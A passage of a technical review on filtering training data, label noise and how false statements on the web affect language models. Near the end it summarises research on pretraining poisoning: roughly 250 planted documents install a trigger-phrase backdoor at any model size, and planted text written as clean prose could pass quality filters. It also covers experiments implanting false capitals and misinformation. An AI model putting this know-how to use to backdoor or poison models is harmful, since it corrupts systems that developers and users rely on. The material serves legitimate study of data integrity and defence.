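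The trouble comes from noise that flips one label more often than the other. If the flip rate varies between inputs but is the same for both labels at each input, and always below one half, the most common label is right everywhere. Im and Grigas cite earlier work showing that learning from the noisy labels alone is then possible. For example, blurred photographs that people mislabel equally often in both directions only slow learning down. At b, the noise affects only one of the two answers and hides its small lead.

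In the same example, a filter built only from the noisy examples at b couldn't determine which label is correct, so it couldn't have an R below 1 in both worlds. To do that, it would need outside information, such as a checked sample or a reliable reference work, or a pattern that links correct answers on different questions.

### When cleaned labels beat raw ones

Filtering out minority answers is a way of cleaning labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares two ways to train a model when m people label every example. One uses all the individual labels, and the other uses only the majority label for each example. Duchi also co-authored the filtering study by Mohri and colleagues.

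If the model family can represent how people really label, raw labels are better than majority labels. With normally distributed inputs and m labellers per example, the variance of the fitted classifier's direction falls as 1/m with raw labels but only as 1/√m with majority labels. With 100 labellers, that is a difference of about ten times, up to a constant. The majority vote discards useful information, because an example on which 90 of 100 people agree gets the same label as one on which all 100 agree. After the vote, only examples very close to an even split still carry information about where the boundary lies, and they make up about 1/√m of the sample.

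The gap depends on how hard the problem is. When nearly every example is close to a coin toss, majority labels do almost as well. When most examples are easy, the gap widens because majority voting can produce labels that a boundary separates perfectly. Many boundaries then fit equally well, so the result is unstable.

Majority labels also make a model overconfident. Its log-odds grow in proportion to √m, where m is the number of people labeling each example. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a model trained on the majority votes of 100 people would turn a true probability of 60% into 98%. Training on the raw labels doesn't cause this. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues also found that models trained on majority labels were less well calibrated and made more mistakes than models trained on raw labels.

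The ranking reverses if the model family can't represent the labelling process. The variance with raw labels then stops falling as m grows, while with majority labels it still falls as 1/√m. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) study linear classifiers trained with the usual kinds of loss. They construct cases in which the best possible classifier is linear, but training on even unlimited raw labels produces a linear classifier that points in an almost unrelated direction. In these cases, training on majority labels from enough people produces the right classifier.

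In a small example, a classifier sees two yes-or-no features, and three inputs are equally common: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). People label (0, 1) positive every time and each of the other two positive 55% of the time, so the best prediction is positive for all three. If we code the labels as +1 and −1, their averages are 0.1, 1 and 0.1, respectively. We then fit one weight per feature by least squares, so that the score is the sum of the weights of the features present.

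With unlimited raw labels, the best weights are −0.23 and 0.67. The score for (1, 0) is therefore negative, which is wrong. Fitting the raw labels takes a lower score for (1, 1) than for (0, 1), which is possible only if the first weight is negative. With majority labels, the target is +1 for all three inputs, both weights are 0.67, and every prediction is right. A model with a third weight, for the two features together, could match all three average labels exactly, so raw labels would do no harm.

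The raw-label model fails because it has to fit how certain people are as well as which answer they favour. If it can't fit both, it may match the certainty more closely but get the answer wrong. Cheng and Duchi prove that, with three or more classes, a mismatch in an arbitrarily small region of inputs can stop a logistic model from learning the best classifier. With two classes and normally distributed inputs, the model still learns the best classifier's direction despite such a mismatch.

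Training on single labels can fail even when the model can represent any function. Cheng and Duchi study how to rank three or more items from pairwise comparisons. No convex training loss that uses one comparison at a time is guaranteed to produce the right ranking. If each training example instead combines at least as many comparisons as there are items, fitting the observed win rates by least squares is enough.

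Mohri and colleagues cite this line of work as agreeing with their experiments. A large model is closer to representing the process that produced the web, including its errors, so it should learn best from raw text, while a small model may do better on cleaned text. The analogy is loose because these results assume many labels for every example and mostly hold only as m grows without limit, whereas the number of statements about each fact varies in a web corpus.

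That difference matters most for rare facts. If each statement has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong ones agree, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time with three statements, 5.8% with five and 0.04% with 25. A filter that keeps only the majority answer would remove almost all errors about capital cities, which many pages mention. On a subject with only three pages, it would delete the correct answer about one time in ten, and the model would be trained only on the wrong one.

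## How good a filter must be

Every filter makes mistakes. Mohri and colleagues' formula treats each question separately and requires only that a filter keep right answers more often than wrong ones. But a trained model applies what it learns from one example to others, so a filter's mistakes on one question can affect the model's answers to other questions. In *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026) solved a small model exactly, which lets us calculate how good a filter must be.

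### Truth, labeller and filter as three directions

Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its answer is yes or no. As in Wang and colleagues' perceptron, the answer depends on which side of a boundary the input falls, and a direction perpendicular to the boundary sets its position. The truth, the labeller and the filter each have their own direction. The labeller represents whoever or whatever wrote the training data.

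The quality of a labeller or filter is its alignment with the truth, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. The error rate is again the angle divided by 180 degrees, so a labeller with an alignment of 0.9 is 25.8 degrees off and wrong on 14.4% of inputs.

Dohmatob and colleagues study two kinds of filter. A label-blind filter uses only the input. Inputs close to the filter's boundary count as hard and those far from it as easy, and the filter keeps either the hard ones or the easy ones. A label-checking filter also drops every example whose label differs from the filter's prediction. The learner receives the surviving examples but not the filter's direction or predictions. It fits one weight per input coordinate by squared loss with weight decay, using labels of +1 and −1, and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum.

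### The error formula and the two rules

Theorem 1 gives the learner's exact error as the number of examples n and the number of coordinates d both grow, with d/n fixed:

error = arccos(m₀/√ν₀) / π

Up to a common factor, m₀ is the component of the trained weights along the truth, and √ν₀ is their total length. The fraction m₀/√ν₀ is therefore the learner's alignment with the truth, and the formula converts it to an error rate. Both m₀ and ν₀ depend on d/n, the weight decay, the three alignments and the filter's rule.

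With unlimited data and no weight decay, the effect of a label-blind filter takes only a few lines to calculate. One coordinate runs along the filter's direction and another at right angles to it, in the plane that contains the labeller. Over the kept examples, the learner's weight on each coordinate is the average of label times coordinate, divided by the average squared coordinate. If the filter points exactly along the truth, the labeller has an alignment of 0.9, and the filter keeps the easiest half, the weights are 1.238/1.857 = 0.667 along the truth and 0.085 across it. The learner is then 7.2 degrees off the truth and errs on 4.0% of examples, against 14.4% without a filter.

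Theorem 2 compares all label-blind rules that keep the same share of the data, again with unlimited data:

- If the labeller and the filter are both close to perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the labeller is imperfect and the filter is close to perfect, keeping the easiest examples gives the lowest error.

Keeping easy examples pulls the learner towards the filter's direction, more strongly as the rule gets stricter. Keeping hard examples leaves the learner close to the labeller. It is therefore better to keep easy examples when the filter is right and hard examples when the labeller is right.

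The theorem does not compare either rule with keeping all the data. With a perfect labeller, a learner trained on unlimited unfiltered data already makes no errors, so selecting hard examples can help only when data is limited.

### Which filters beat a labeller that errs 14.4% of the time

The table shows the learner's error after filtering, with unlimited data and the same labeller. "Unrelated" means the filter and the labeller deviate from the truth at right angles to each other.

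| Filter's own error | Label-checking, no difficulty rule | Label-blind, easiest half | Label-blind, hardest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| 14.4%, unrelated | 10.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| 30%, unrelated | 17.6% | 13.8% | 14.3% |

The label-checking column follows from a symmetry between the filter and the labeller. The filter keeps exactly the examples on which the two agree, so swapping their directions would leave the kept examples and their labels unchanged. The best-fitting direction therefore lies halfway between them. The halving in the perceptron of Wang and colleagues has the same cause. Dohmatob and colleagues' own formula for label-checking filters gives 8.2% for a perfect filter because it treats the coordinates of the kept inputs as uncorrelated. That is true for label-blind filters, but the coordinates are correlated when a filter compares labels.

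A filter can be worse than the labeller and still help. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, a label-checking filter lowers the error as long as it is wrong on fewer than about 23% of inputs. At that break-even point, it keeps 38% of the wrong labels and 79% of the right ones, which gives an R of 0.48. R has to be well below Mohri and colleagues' threshold of 1 here because the filter's mistakes all lie on one side of the truth and the learner has only one direction to fit.

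How much the filter's mistakes overlap with the labeller's matters as much as how many each makes. A filter that makes the same mistakes as the labeller drops nothing. If the filter's direction is 25.8 degrees from the truth on the side opposite the labeller's, the direction halfway between them is the true one, and the learner makes no errors. This is a reason to build a filter from different sources than the corpus it filters.

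Making a label-blind filter stricter can lower or raise the learner's error. With a perfect filter, keeping only the easiest fifth of the data lowers the error to 0.3%. With a filter that is wrong 30% of the time, keeping the easiest half or the easiest fifth helps slightly, but keeping only the easiest 1% gives an error of about 18%, because the learner has moved most of the way to the filter's direction.

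### Four combinations of data and labels

Results differ when data is limited. Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random set of the same size. They did this for 100 and 5,000 examples, and with a perfect and an imperfect labeller.

| | Perfect labeller | Imperfect labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| 5,000 examples | Keep a small, hard share | Keep everything |

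The published settings for the perfect-labeller results list a filter with an alignment of 1 with the truth and 0.5 with the labeller, which is impossible when the labeller and the truth are the same direction. Consistent values give the same pattern. For 200 coordinates, 5,000 examples, and a perfect labeller and filter, Theorem 1 gives an error of 4.9% with all the data, 2.1% with the hardest half and 1.1% with the hardest 8%, or 400 examples. Without a filter, the learner would need about 100,000 examples to reach 1.1%.

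The gain comes from the labels jumping from −1 to +1 within a narrow band around the boundary, which makes the learner fit a steep slope along the true direction. The random slopes it picks up in the other 199 directions do not get steeper in the same way, so they matter less. Keeping about two examples per coordinate works best. With fewer, the random slopes outweigh the true one.

The idea goes back to Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), who analysed a perceptron trained on a perfect teacher's labels in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. They found that keeping easy examples works better when data is scarce, and keeping hard ones works better when it is abundant. Easy examples show roughly where the decision boundary is, and hard ones fix its exact position. Dohmatob and colleagues extended the analysis to an imperfect labeller.

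### "Keep everything" and "remove wrong labels"

The bottom-right cell of the grid describes a filter that used only the inputs, kept the hardest ones, and was no better aligned with the truth than the labeller was. The hardest inputs are those near the boundary, where an imperfect labeller is wrong most often, so this filter concentrates the wrong labels. The result therefore doesn't contradict the previous section, in which removing wrong answers was most useful when many answers were wrong.

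A filter that checks labels reverses this, because hard examples are the most useful ones if their labels are right but among the most harmful if they are wrong. With the 14.4% labeller and unlimited data, a perfect label-blind filter that keeps the hardest half leaves the error at 13.2%. If the filter also drops the mislabelled examples from that half, 37% of the data remains and the error falls to 3.8%, lower than the 7.2% from checking labels without regard to difficulty. As this filter keeps only inputs closer and closer to the boundary, the error goes to zero.

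Real filters have to tell mislabelled examples from informative ones. *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (2023) warns that most pruning methods favour examples on which the model is uncertain. Mislabelled examples look uncertain too, so these methods can mistake them for informative ones. Better scores exist, at least for random errors. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) tested one on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, after giving 10,000 of them random wrong labels. When the method kept half of the photographs, only 116 of the mislabelled ones remained, which gives an R of about 0.02. The method used no trusted reference.

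### ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the rules on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A model trained on part of the collection labelled the images and chose which ones to keep, and the team then trained a new model on the result. They varied the labelling model's quality by changing how many images it had trained on, and kept the total number of training steps the same throughout.

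Keeping the easy images gave a lower error with 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones was better with 1.2 million, and the new model then came close to one trained on the true labels. This matches the direction of Theorem 2, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiment because it assumes a nearly perfect filter, and the filter here was exactly as good as the labeller. In the linear model with unlimited data, a label-blind filter that points the same way as the labeller changes nothing, whichever examples it keeps.

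The experiment changed the amount of data and the quality of the labels together, so it can't separate their effects. The amount of data is a more likely explanation, because Sorscher and colleagues had already found the same switch from easy to hard examples as data grows when the labels were perfect.

### Training on a model's own output

As the web fills with machine-written text, earlier models increasingly supply the labels in training data. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated it on ImageNet by repeatedly retraining a model on its own labels. Performance fell from round to round when they used all the images, but stayed stable when they kept only examples they describe as hard and valid.

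The linear model suggests that filtering can limit the error that builds up when each generation of a model trains on labels from the one before. Suppose a perfect labeller labels the first generation's data, and each generation then labels the data for the next. Every generation trains on 5,000 fresh inputs with 200 coordinates. Each round adds a random deviation, and in many dimensions these deviations rarely cancel, so the error grows from 4.9% after one round to about 15% after ten. If each generation keeps only the hardest 8% of its inputs, judged by the previous generation's boundary, the error after ten rounds is about 3.4%.

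That filter contains no outside information. It slows the drift by reducing the random error in each round, but it can't undo a mistake already in the chain. A filter that checks labels against the truth can correct such mistakes. With unlimited data, each round halves the learner's error, from 14.4% to 7.2%, 3.6% and 1.8%. The gains from even a weak outside check could add up in this way over many rounds. *Escaping Collapse* studies how much curation is needed for continual improvement, with an analysis inspired by boosting, a method that combines many barely useful learners into an accurate one. Its experiments concentrate labelling effort on the most challenging examples.

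### The AIME scores

Dohmatob and colleagues also use their theory to explain two seemingly conflicting results about mathematical reasoning. Both come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong high-school students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

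| Training examples | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

A model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored higher on the whole exam than one trained on 114,000, but models trained on the larger sets scored far higher on the hardest questions. Dohmatob and colleagues explain this by treating the starting model as the labeller. They argue that it is good at most of the questions, so a few hard examples are enough to refine it, but that it labels the hardest questions poorly, so more data is better for those.

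The evidence for the first half is weak. The 56.7% comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and includes a technique applied at test time. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without this, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 50.0%, slightly below the model trained on 114,000. The test has 30 questions, so the whole range from 50.0% to 56.7% is two questions.

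The labeller also differs from the one in the theory. Google's Gemini, not the Qwen model, wrote the solutions to the 1,000 questions. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then favoured long solutions across 50 subject areas. They did not require correct answers, and their grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions. Under the theory, keeping hard examples from a labeller that is wrong nearly half the time should work badly. The examples may have worked because the model learned from them to reason at length and check its own work, and a wrong final answer matters less for learning that style.

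The scores for the hardest questions come from *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, by Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They took their training solutions from DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, and discarded the ones with wrong answers, so more data probably didn't help by making up for poor labels. They suggest that long solutions fail because every step can go wrong. On one question, a model trained on a small curated set got four steps right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Those rates multiply to 19%, and the model solved the whole question in 12.5% of attempts. More examples made the steps more reliable, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples until it levelled off near 65%.

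The two teams also disagree about whether the choice of examples matters. Muennighoff and colleagues report that choosing at random, or by length or diversity alone, lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average. Sun and colleagues found a difference of about one percentage point between a set built to resemble the test questions and a random one.

### What depends on the linear model

The main results don't depend on squared loss. The halfway rule for label-checking filters follows from symmetry, so it holds for any of the usual losses. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) covers logistic regression, which is closer to how language models train. In one of its examples, 20% of the labels are randomly flipped. A first model trains on all the data, and a second trains only on the examples the first got right, which reduces the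 effect of the noise.

Linearity matters much more. Dohmatob and colleagues also solved a version with numeric labels, where a linear learner can reproduce the labeller exactly. If the labels have no added noise and the kept examples outnumber the coordinates, those examples determine the labeller's weights, so no label-blind filter changes the result. The filter helps only if it leaves fewer examples than coordinates. The learner then takes the smallest weights that fit, and mainly follows the direction that the filter emphasises. With an alignment of 0.9 and a perfect filter, this can reduce the squared error from 0.20 to 0.01, but only by discarding almost all of the data.

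Label-blind filters have more power in the yes-or-no version because its learner can't match the labels exactly and has to extend what it learns from easy inputs to hard ones. A large language model is less restricted. A label-blind filter changes only the distribution of inputs (a covariate shift), so a model with enough capacity would learn the same answers to the kept inputs with or without it. Such a model can't reach the 4.0% in the first table unless it generalises from easy inputs to hard ones as a straight boundary does. Only a filter that takes the answers into account can change what the model learns about a given question.

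## Whether false statements on the web average out

By the formula of Mohri and colleagues, even a perfect filter gains only 0.01 nats on a question that 99% of the relevant pages answer correctly. The benefit of removing false statements therefore depends on how many web pages are wrong and whether they agree with each other.

### Pages for and against an answer

Mohri and colleagues briefly checked how often Common Crawl contradicts the right answer to an exam question. They took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched the crawl for pages that shared a keyword with each question, and had GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the pages. The table gives the average number of pages per question. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of pages supporting the right answer among those that either support or contradict it.

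| Subject | Support the answer | Contradict it | Related, but neither | Unrelated | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 | 94% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 | 92% |

If every question in medical genetics had the average share, a perfect filter would gain at most 0.08 nats. But the contradicting pages may be concentrated on a few questions. An average of 0.23 contradicting pages per question could mean one such page on nearly a quarter of the questions, which would do little harm. It could also mean a dozen on one question in fifty, and a model would probably learn the wrong answer to those questions.

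The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation. Mohri and colleagues picked them because the questions contain very rare keywords, which make relevant pages easy to find. People who use the name of a rare genetic disorder mostly know something about it, and few people have a reason to spread false versions of a textbook answer. Contested claims are about subjects that many people discuss in ordinary words, and some people who write about them are selling something or campaigning. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that the crawl contains conspiracy theories and that a model trained on all of it probably learns some inaccuracies.

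In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimated how many pages in three open training corpora support each of 12 disputed medical claims. For each claim, they collected pages where its two keywords, such as "fluoride" and "cancer", appeared within 200 characters of each other, then had GPT-4o judge the stance of up to 100 of them. The table shows seven of the claims in two of the corpora. The percentage is the share of pages supporting the claim among those that took a side, and the number in brackets is the estimated total of supporting pages.

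| Disputed claim | Dolma | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) |
| Gerson therapy, a special diet, treats cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% (1,800) | 54% (30) |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% (27,000) | – |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% (330) | 4% (1) |

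These shares are far below the 92% to 100% share of right answers in the exam subjects. In all three corpora, most pages that took a side on magnet therapy or fluoride supported the false claim, and none of the three models trained on those corpora denied either claim.

The models' errors followed the share of pages supporting a false claim more closely than the number of those pages, which is expected if a model's answer works like a vote among similar examples. Dolma has an estimated 46,000 pages that link vaccines to autism, but about 100,000 that reject the link. For magnet therapy, it has only about 330 pages that support the treatment and 170 that reject it. The evidence is thin because it covers only 12 claims and a few models, all of which had further training after pretraining.

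The wording of a question also mattered. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it. When they asked how the supposed effect works, as if it were real, 31% did. A question that takes the claim for granted resembles the pages written by people who believe it, so those pages get more weight in the vote.

Ordinary filters do little to remove such claims. C4 is heavily cleaned, but for six of the ten claims found in both C4 and Dolma, the share of pages supporting the false claim was higher in C4. The counts in C4 are small, and C4 isn't a filtered copy of Dolma, so the comparison doesn't measure any filter's R. But C4's rules mostly concern the form of a page, and a page on magnet therapy can be well formed.

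Filtering by type of website might work better. The pages for the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news sites, and very few came from journals or medical encyclopedias. But removing those sites would also remove useful pages. Commercial health sites supplied 48% of the sampled pages that use "inh" to mean inhalation, as doctors do in their notes.

### Random errors and consistent ones

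When wrong pages disagree with each other, the right answer can be the most common one even if most pages are wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models also give the right answer a higher probability than its frequency in the training data. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, mostly arithmetic and algebra. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

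The usual test is misleading because it compares the probability of the right solution with that of only one wrong solution. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its data and so gives the right solution a probability of 50%. If it splits the other 50% evenly among ten wrong solutions, each gets 5%. The right solution is then ten times as likely as any one wrong solution, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

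Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could produce:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. The table compares the two measures. The column for the single false rule uses only problems where the right and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter solutions automatically get more probability.

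| Parameters | Random errors: usual test | Random errors: share | Single false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, only the largest model gave the right solution more than half of the probability, by a margin of nine points. Small models also give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, which lowers their scores, so a score far below 50% doesn't mean that a small model favours errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%.

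On a second corpus, where each problem was solved either correctly or incorrectly and problems often recurred, the share with random errors was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million. When the errors followed a single false rule, the share again stayed at about 50%.

When errors take many different forms, the right answer can still be the most probable one. Models with 86 million parameters that always wrote their most probable next character solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but 35.5% after training with a single false rule. This agrees with the theory of label noise.

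Random errors also lowered the probability of the right solution less than the vote formula predicts. With four random errors for every right solution, the formula gives the right solution a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%, which lowers the KL divergence from 1.61 to 1.02 nats. So the formula probably overstates what a developer gains by removing scattered mistakes, at least in arithmetic, where a model can learn to calculate the answer.

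### The explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for the truth by compression. A model that predicts text well also compresses it well, so training might favour the correct system because it is simpler. Random errors have to be memorised one by one, but a false rule is short to store. If this explanation is right, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. He tested this in two ways.

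In one experiment, each type of problem had up to ten false rules, and each error came from one chosen at random. The models' accuracy on the usual test rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. The correct answer's share of the probability did not rise, and was 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7% respectively. The models had only divided the probability of the wrong answers among more forms, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that false statements average out.

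In the other experiment, a single false rule added a constant from a table of 1 to 64 constants to a product. As the table grew, the right solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against every wrong solution the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models hadn't learned the longer tables and instead spread their probability over the entries. Krestnikov now treats both experiments as evidence against his original explanation, and regards compression only as a motivation for the work.

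The same experiment produced an exception he can't explain. With a table of one constant, the error is a single consistent rule, yet models of every size gave the right solution more than half of the probability. This rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, so the models may have failed to favor the right solution over the other consistent errors partly because of how those errors were built.

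A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each, and varied how the wrong answers in the corpus were chosen. When the choice was random, the right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. When the choice depended on one visible digit, which a model could learn to predict, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The right answer still beat the wrong answer used in the corpus, and the lower share could also mean that the models had learned the arithmetic less well. The results hardly changed with model size, so larger models don't seem better at rejecting consistent errors.

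Longer training does not reliably fix the problem either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true. Its prompts contained obviously true or false claims, such as one that the Renaissance began in Japan, followed by surprising truths and common misconceptions for the model to judge. The model's ability to tell these apart repeatedly rose and fell during pretraining.

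Misremembered dates and typing mistakes on the web differ from page to page, so they resemble Krestnikov's random errors, while urban legends and health myths repeat the same false story. Filtering should help most with the repeated stories, but a filter trained only on the crawl is least able to recognise them.

### Falsehoods added to existing models

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, studied falsehoods in larger models by continuing to train eight existing ones, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short statements about capital cities. For each of 11 countries, they added 1,000 statements that named the wrong capital. Matched control models received the same number of true statements.

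When the prompt asked directly for the capital, the models rated the false city above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The share of false statements in training was very high, at about 35% of the tokens in the runs on two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). The 465 true statements about each affected country made up only 32% of all statements about it.

At half the dose, the true statements were 48% of the total, and these two models each favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. That is close to what a vote among the new statements alone would give. If the match isn't a coincidence, the capitals that the models had learned in pretraining had little influence compared with a few hundred recent sentences. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to pretraining, where true and false pages are mixed together.

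Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models used the false capitals in a game. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models, although the share of correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The increase may have been small because the game's questions look less like the false statements than the direct prompts do, so the models relied more on what they had learned earlier.

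Further training on other text didn't remove the false capitals. After 2,048 more training steps without any statements about the affected countries, one model's false answers had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but didn't always restore performance in the game. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time, yet picked the right city in 10.8% of games, which is below chance. Control models with the same extra training did so in 88.4%. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they do on the web, the corrected models picked the right city in 82.7% of games.

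A broad benchmark would miss this kind of damage. Continued training on false capitals cut a 9-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 4.4 points, but training on true ones cut it by only 0.3 points less, a difference that could be due to chance.

Tian and Rizoiu's second case used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on other text mixed with 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The trained models then answered 12 questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson, in three separate runs per condition.

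| Training passages | Answers with arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected versions of the posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the number 183, while others gave 13 or 133 arrests. To separate the effect of the number from that of the story, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that paired 24 or 183 people with either "charges" or "arrests for arson". The arrest wording led to false arrest stories in 58% of answers with the number 24 and 67% with 183, while the charges wording never did. A filter that only checked figures against a reference work would pass "24 people arrested for arson", and the model would learn the false story from it.

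The experiment covers one small model and one family of claims. It also made it easy for a falsehood to take hold, because the original model never mentioned arson arrests in its answers, and the added passages probably supplied most of its information about the subject.

### Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that deliberately planting a behaviour in a model does not take proportionally more malicious documents in a larger corpus, whereas it would if false statements simply averaged out. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added a small number of documents that taught the model to misbehave after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size and 100 were not, even though the largest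 models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The vote among similar examples may explain this, because the result depends on how common the malicious documents are among those that resemble the input, not in the whole corpus. Hardly any clean document contains the phrase, so the malicious ones have nearly all of the votes whenever it appears, even with twenty times more clean text. The minimum number of malicious documents needs a separate explanation, since the formula assumes a model that has already learned from every document. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include such documents.

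The same reasoning gives a different result for a falsehood about a popular subject. If 10,000 pages have the right answer, 250 false ones lower its share only to 98%. If 100 pages have it, the share falls to 29%. When the corpus grows twentyfold, the number of right pages grows too, so a fixed number of false ones has less effect. A fixed number should therefore keep its effect only on inputs that the clean text hardly covers, which include many obscure facts as well as planted phrases. This is an inference from the formula. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because the behaviour always depended on a phrase and not on a question that clean text also answers.

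It would also give strict filters one advantage that R doesn't capture. If RefinedWeb's rules, which keep 13% of the crawl, treated malicious documents like all others, about 33 of 250 would survive, fewer than the 100 that failed. But anyone planting documents could write clean prose that passes the rules, or plant more documents.

### Damage from random corruption

Planted documents can leave a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the opposite case, the general loss of quality from corrupted text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4 text, with a share ε of the tokens coming from gibberish or from passages that switched into French. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained on uncorrupted data for the same number of tokens.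 The relative increase approximately followed a power law,

increase = C × ε^a,

where C and a come from the fit.

Standard theory predicts a = 2. A model trained on clean data sits at the lowest point of its loss. Corruption at rate ε moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the lowest point the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the corruption would cut the damage by three-quarters. In the experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training. Halder and colleagues report that a is near 1 early in training, then falls for smaller models and rises for larger ones.

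To explain this, they solved a model of linear regression in which each example concerns one of many separate items and a few clean examples are extreme. A number q measures how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent a is q/(q + 2) when each item has only a few clean examples and 2 − 2/q when each has very many. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the corruption to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of 4 when clean examples are scarce and by a factor of 21 when they are plentiful.

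The difference comes from how corruption is spread across items. When each item has few clean examples, a single corrupted one can ruin the estimate for that item, and ε determines how many items this happens to. When clean examples are plentiful, every item has some corruption, but the clean data dilutes it. Rare subjects on the web are in the first situation and popular ones in the second, which agrees with the argument from local prevalence.

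These experiments can't show how much false statements matter, because gibberish and French contain no false answers to the test questions, and perplexity hardly measures truth. Halder and colleagues also stopped every run at a fixed number of tokens, so the corrupted text replaced clean text, and the models couldn't recover with longer training the way Mohri and colleagues' large models did.

### Errors from a clean corpus

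A model would still give false answers if a filter removed every false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from other information. Their minimum error rate is based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

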